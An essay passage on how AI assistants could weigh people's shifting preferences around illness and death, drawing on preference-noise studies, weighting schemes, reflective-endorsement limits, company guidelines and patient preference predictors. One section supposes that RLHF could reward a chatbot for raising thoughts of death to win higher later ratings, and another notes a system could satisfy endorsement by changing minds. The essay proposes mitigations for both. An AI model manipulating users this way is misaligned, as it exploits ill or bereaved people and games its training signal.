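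Their alternative is to train an assistant to meet standards for a good assistant that they want society to agree on. A good assistant admits that it isn't sure what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It lets her values develop without manipulating them. Developers could train for this with existing methods, by having people judge whether each response is good assistance.

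This is sensible advice for the lawyer's assistant, and close to how the law treats a capable patient. It helps less with Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests. A good human assistant would probably remind her of her earlier instruction and then order the food. That respects her present decision but makes the instruction almost useless, since she gave it because she expected to change her mind.

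### Whether choices show why someone changed

To use this distinction, an assistant would have to know whether someone had learned something, changed her values or just answered carelessly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how often people's answers change when nothing in particular has happened to them. Participants saw pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and alcohol use before diagnosis.

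Participants had up to five sessions over about two weeks, each with 60 comparisons. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

When participants faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choice difficult. Even so, this means that a consistent answer isn't necessarily well considered.

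Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict each person's choices. The models made more mistakes with people whose answers were unstable. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable group. Predictions for the least stable group usually got worse as time passed after training.

Some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a system should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Stated reasons can be wrong too, as the research on posttraumatic growth found, but they would at least show whether the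 lawyer was relying on a mistaken prognosis.

The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions about strangers, so the figures don't measure how patients' own priorities change, but they are a useful baseline. If up to a fifth of answers to a hard question change within two weeks for no obvious reason, an assistant shouldn't treat one changed answer from the lawyer as a new set of values. It would have better grounds for doing so if she gave the same new answer on several days.

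### An illustration with three answers

If an assistant can't tell why someone's answers differ, its developers may be tempted to average them. For example, a woman might rate the importance of work at 7 out of 10 in ordinary life, 3 just after a diagnosis and 5.5 a year later.

| Weights for the ratings of 7, 3 and 5.5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 5.2 |
| 1, 0.2 and 1 | 6.0 |
| 1, 4 and 1 | 4.1 |

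The weights in the middle row follow the standard statistical rule of weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates. If her answers after the diagnosis have five times the variance of the others, their weight is one-fifth, or 0.2. Someone who believes that illness shows people what matters might choose the weights in the bottom row. If the assistant recommends shorter hours whenever the average is below 5, it will do so only with the bottom row's weights.

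These two people agree about what she said on each occasion but disagree about whether the middle answer deserves a weight of 0.2 or 4, and the arithmetic can't settle that. The statistical rule assumes that all three answers measure one unchanging quantity, with some error, so it is less neutral than it looks. If her values changed, each answer may have been exactly right when she gave it, and the average of 5.2 would not describe her at any of the three times.

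A low variance wouldn't settle the matter either. A depressed patient might say 3 every day for two months, and the rule would give her answer a high weight.

Developers can also choose weights without realising it. A patient with little to do may talk to her assistant all day. If it records 20 ratings of 3 while she is ill and one rating at each of the other times, counting every rating equally lowers the average to 3.3. If she were too ill to type, her preferences during the illness would have almost no influence on the average.

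Another way to combine the answers is to multiply the satisfaction scores. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) do this in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* for an imagined assistant that books restaurants for five friends. They treat each friend at different times as separate individuals, so one very low score drags down the result for everyone. The lawyer's invented scores for the two jobs give 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 for the partnership and 4 × 9 × 5 = 180 for shorter hours, whereas the averages were much closer, at 5.7 and 6.0. Multiplication favours whichever self would be unhappiest, here the one in hospital. A frightened patient shouldn't get extra influence over the next thirty years just because she feels most strongly, though the method may be reasonable for five friends.

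### Judging from the end

Instead of averaging, developers could require that a person approve of the result when she looks back on it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include this among five limits on how a system may influence people's preferences. They call it reflective endorsement. If τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preference state at the final time T, the requirement is

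D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where D is how dissatisfied she is in retrospect and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow. D is high if she would have preferred some change that was readily available. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' final reward, this is a limit on what the system may do and not the thing it tries to maximise.

The choice of T matters. If T is a week after the heart attack, the lawyer must approve while she is still frightened, and if it is a year later, when she is mostly back in her old routine. If it is the end of her life, her deathbed self has a veto, with all the problems of deathbed judgement. A dying patient's will to live can change greatly within a day, so her verdict might depend on whether someone asked before or after she got relief from breathlessness.

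Kanwal and Tran say they judge from the final state "for simplicity", and they mention alternatives such as requiring approval over a period of time. That seems better for someone seriously ill, because no single bad day would decide the matter. But if the period covers both her hospital stay and the following year, there might be no option she approves of throughout.

A system could also meet the requirement by changing her mind. If she regrets resigning, it might persuade her that she never liked the law. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits guards against this by restricting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as how those preferences would have developed with minimal intervention. The heart attack would be part of the baseline, so the limit would restrain the assistant without treating the heart attack's effects as manipulation.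 The limit is hard to apply because nobody can observe how the lawyer would have felt without the assistant.

Two of Kanwal and Tran's other limits suit her case better. A system shouldn't worsen any factual errors that affect her preferences, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Neither limit requires anyone to decide which of her selves is right. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch and haven't tested it on people.

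### What companies tell their systems

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the goals behind them. Under these guidelines, Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It should encourage only the kinds of reliance on it that a person "would endorse on reflection". It should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want.

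This suggests that Claude should tell the lawyer its concerns about resigning from a hospital bed, ask what she hopes to achieve, and then do as she decides. That approach suits most everyday requests. The guidelines don't specify which of her considered opinions counts when the one she forms in hospital differs from the one she forms at the office. They describe how Anthropic intends its models to behave, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not always do so.

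OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told its models that they exist to help users, not flatter them. That rules out praising the lawyer's plan just because she is ill and would like to hear it, but it doesn't settle whether helping her means sending the letter.

### How a system could gain by raising thoughts of death

Carroll and colleagues don't discuss death, but their model suggests a risk in RLHF, which they compare to final reward because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by improving its answer or by influencing the rater, for example through flattery.

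Suppose people rate warm, simple advice such as "put your family first" more highly after thinking about death. A chatbot that brought up death would then get better ratings for such advice. Training on those ratings could reinforce this habit even if no one intended it and the chatbot had no theory of why it works.

Suppose a chatbot usually earns 7 points for each reply. A reply that brings up death earns only 5, because it is unwelcome, but every later reply in that conversation earns 8. A chatbot that brings up death in its first reply is behind by 14 points to 13 after two replies, level at 21 after three, and ahead by 29 to 28 after four. Developers who trained it only on single replies would remove this incentive to bring up death, unless the reminder raised the rating of the reply that contained it, for example by making a reader tearful and thankful.

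There is no evidence here that any AI system has learned to do this. The laboratory research also suggests that brief reminders of death have little reliable effect on most people, in which case a chatbot would gain little from them. The risk is probably greater with people who are already ill or bereaved. A chatbot could influence them without frightening them, by repeatedly returning to a subject already on their minds.

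Giving extra weight to what people say near death would also increase the risk of manipulation. Anyone who wanted to influence a user's recorded preferences could do it more easily by first getting her to think about dying. A company selling funeral plans or a relative hoping for a change to a will would have an obvious reason to try. This is an argument against such a rule even for people who believe that deathbed preferences are wiser, because the rule would also give extra weight to preferences produced by manipulation.

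Developers could reduce the risk by leaving ratings from conversations about death out of training. They could also check whether their chatbot brings up death more often than users do, and whether its ratings rise afterwards. Collecting ratings a month later would help if the effect wears off, although a chatbot that talks to someone every day could still influence that person's later rating. Banning the subject would be a mistake, since people need to discuss death when they write a will or choose a hospice.

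### Software that predicts patients' wishes

An assistant can ask the lawyer to wait or explain her reasons, but a doctor can't ask an unconscious patient. Few patients have left an advance directive that covers their exact situation, so doctors usually ask relatives. According to a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 per cent of the time. If there were two equally common choices, guessing would be right about half the time.

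In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what people with similar characteristics, such as age and religion, want in a similar condition. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records. Its predictions might reflect that a 70-year-old had written for years about dreading dependence on machines, which a survey of 70-year-olds would miss.

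Because developers can't ask an unconscious patient, they can compare a prediction with what people say while they are capable, usually about an imagined illness. A predictor that matched 80 per cent of those answers might still be less accurate for people who had the illness, if being ill changes what they want. A better test would use patients who lose capacity briefly and recover. Researchers could record the prediction while a patient was unconscious and ask her afterwards what she would have wanted, although knowing how the treatment turned out might affect her answer.

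Keswani and colleagues' 2025 study offers indirect evidence about personalised predictors. Models trained on one person's earlier choices made fewer mistakes than a language model trained on everyone's answers together. This favours personal data, but the comparison used GPT-2, a small and old language model, and the participants were choosing between strangers. They had also made dozens of very similar choices for the models to learn from, whereas hardly anyone has made dozens of choices about ventilators. (One of the paper's authors, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.)

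One objection is that a statistical prediction doesn't respect the patient as an individual, even when it is correct. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared it to convicting someone on statistics alone. If 80 per cent of women like the lawyer would refuse a ventilator, that fact about other women isn't her reason for refusing one. Supporters can fairly reply that a relative's guess often rests on similar generalisations and is less accurate, and that a relative who sees the prediction can still overrule it with something the patient once said. A personalised predictor partly avoids the objection by using the patient's own words, but it needs access to private messages that she may not have wanted her doctor or family to use.

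Developers also have to decide whether to train the software on records from when people were healthy or from when they were ill. Suppose an unconscious patient has a 10 per cent chance of cure with intensive chemotherapy. In Slevin's survey, the typical cancer patient would have accepted those odds, but the typical person without cancer would not. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers would predict that she would refuse, and one trained on patients' answers would predict that she would accept. Each could be very accurate about the people it was trained on, so a higher accuracy score wouldn't show which one to use.

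If the patient is likely to wake up, there is a good case for using records of what she wanted while ill, because they better predict what she will say when she wakes, and the law would let her decide then, whatever she had wanted before. If she will never regain capacity, there is no later decision to predict. The choice then depends on whether her earlier or her present self has authority, which Dworkin and his critics dispute.

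Records from illness also leave out people who were too sick or confused to answer, and patients who refused treatment and died early leave fewer records than those who accepted it and lived. The records include wishes that people expressed while in pain or depressed, which a predictor could attribute to patients whose pain is under control.

By default, a personalised predictor is likely to favour the preferences a person expressed while healthy. If the lawyer wrote 5,000 messages in ten healthy years and 100 during her illness, the later messages make up about 2 per cent of the total. A developer could give them more weight, but would have to say how much and why, as with the three ratings.

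A hospital that is short of money shouldn't choose the training records by itself, because healthy people's answers would lead to more refusals of expensive treatment, at least if they resembled those in Slevin's survey. It would be safer to run both predictors and show the family both results. The choice of records matters only if the results differ. The family would then know that the answer depends on whether the patient would have reacted to illness as other patients do, and they may remember how she reacted to an earlier illness.

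People could also say in advance which records they would want a predictor to use. Most would do so while well, so the healthy self would again be deciding for the ill one. A doctor could reduce this problem by asking again after a diagnosis, while the patient can still answer.
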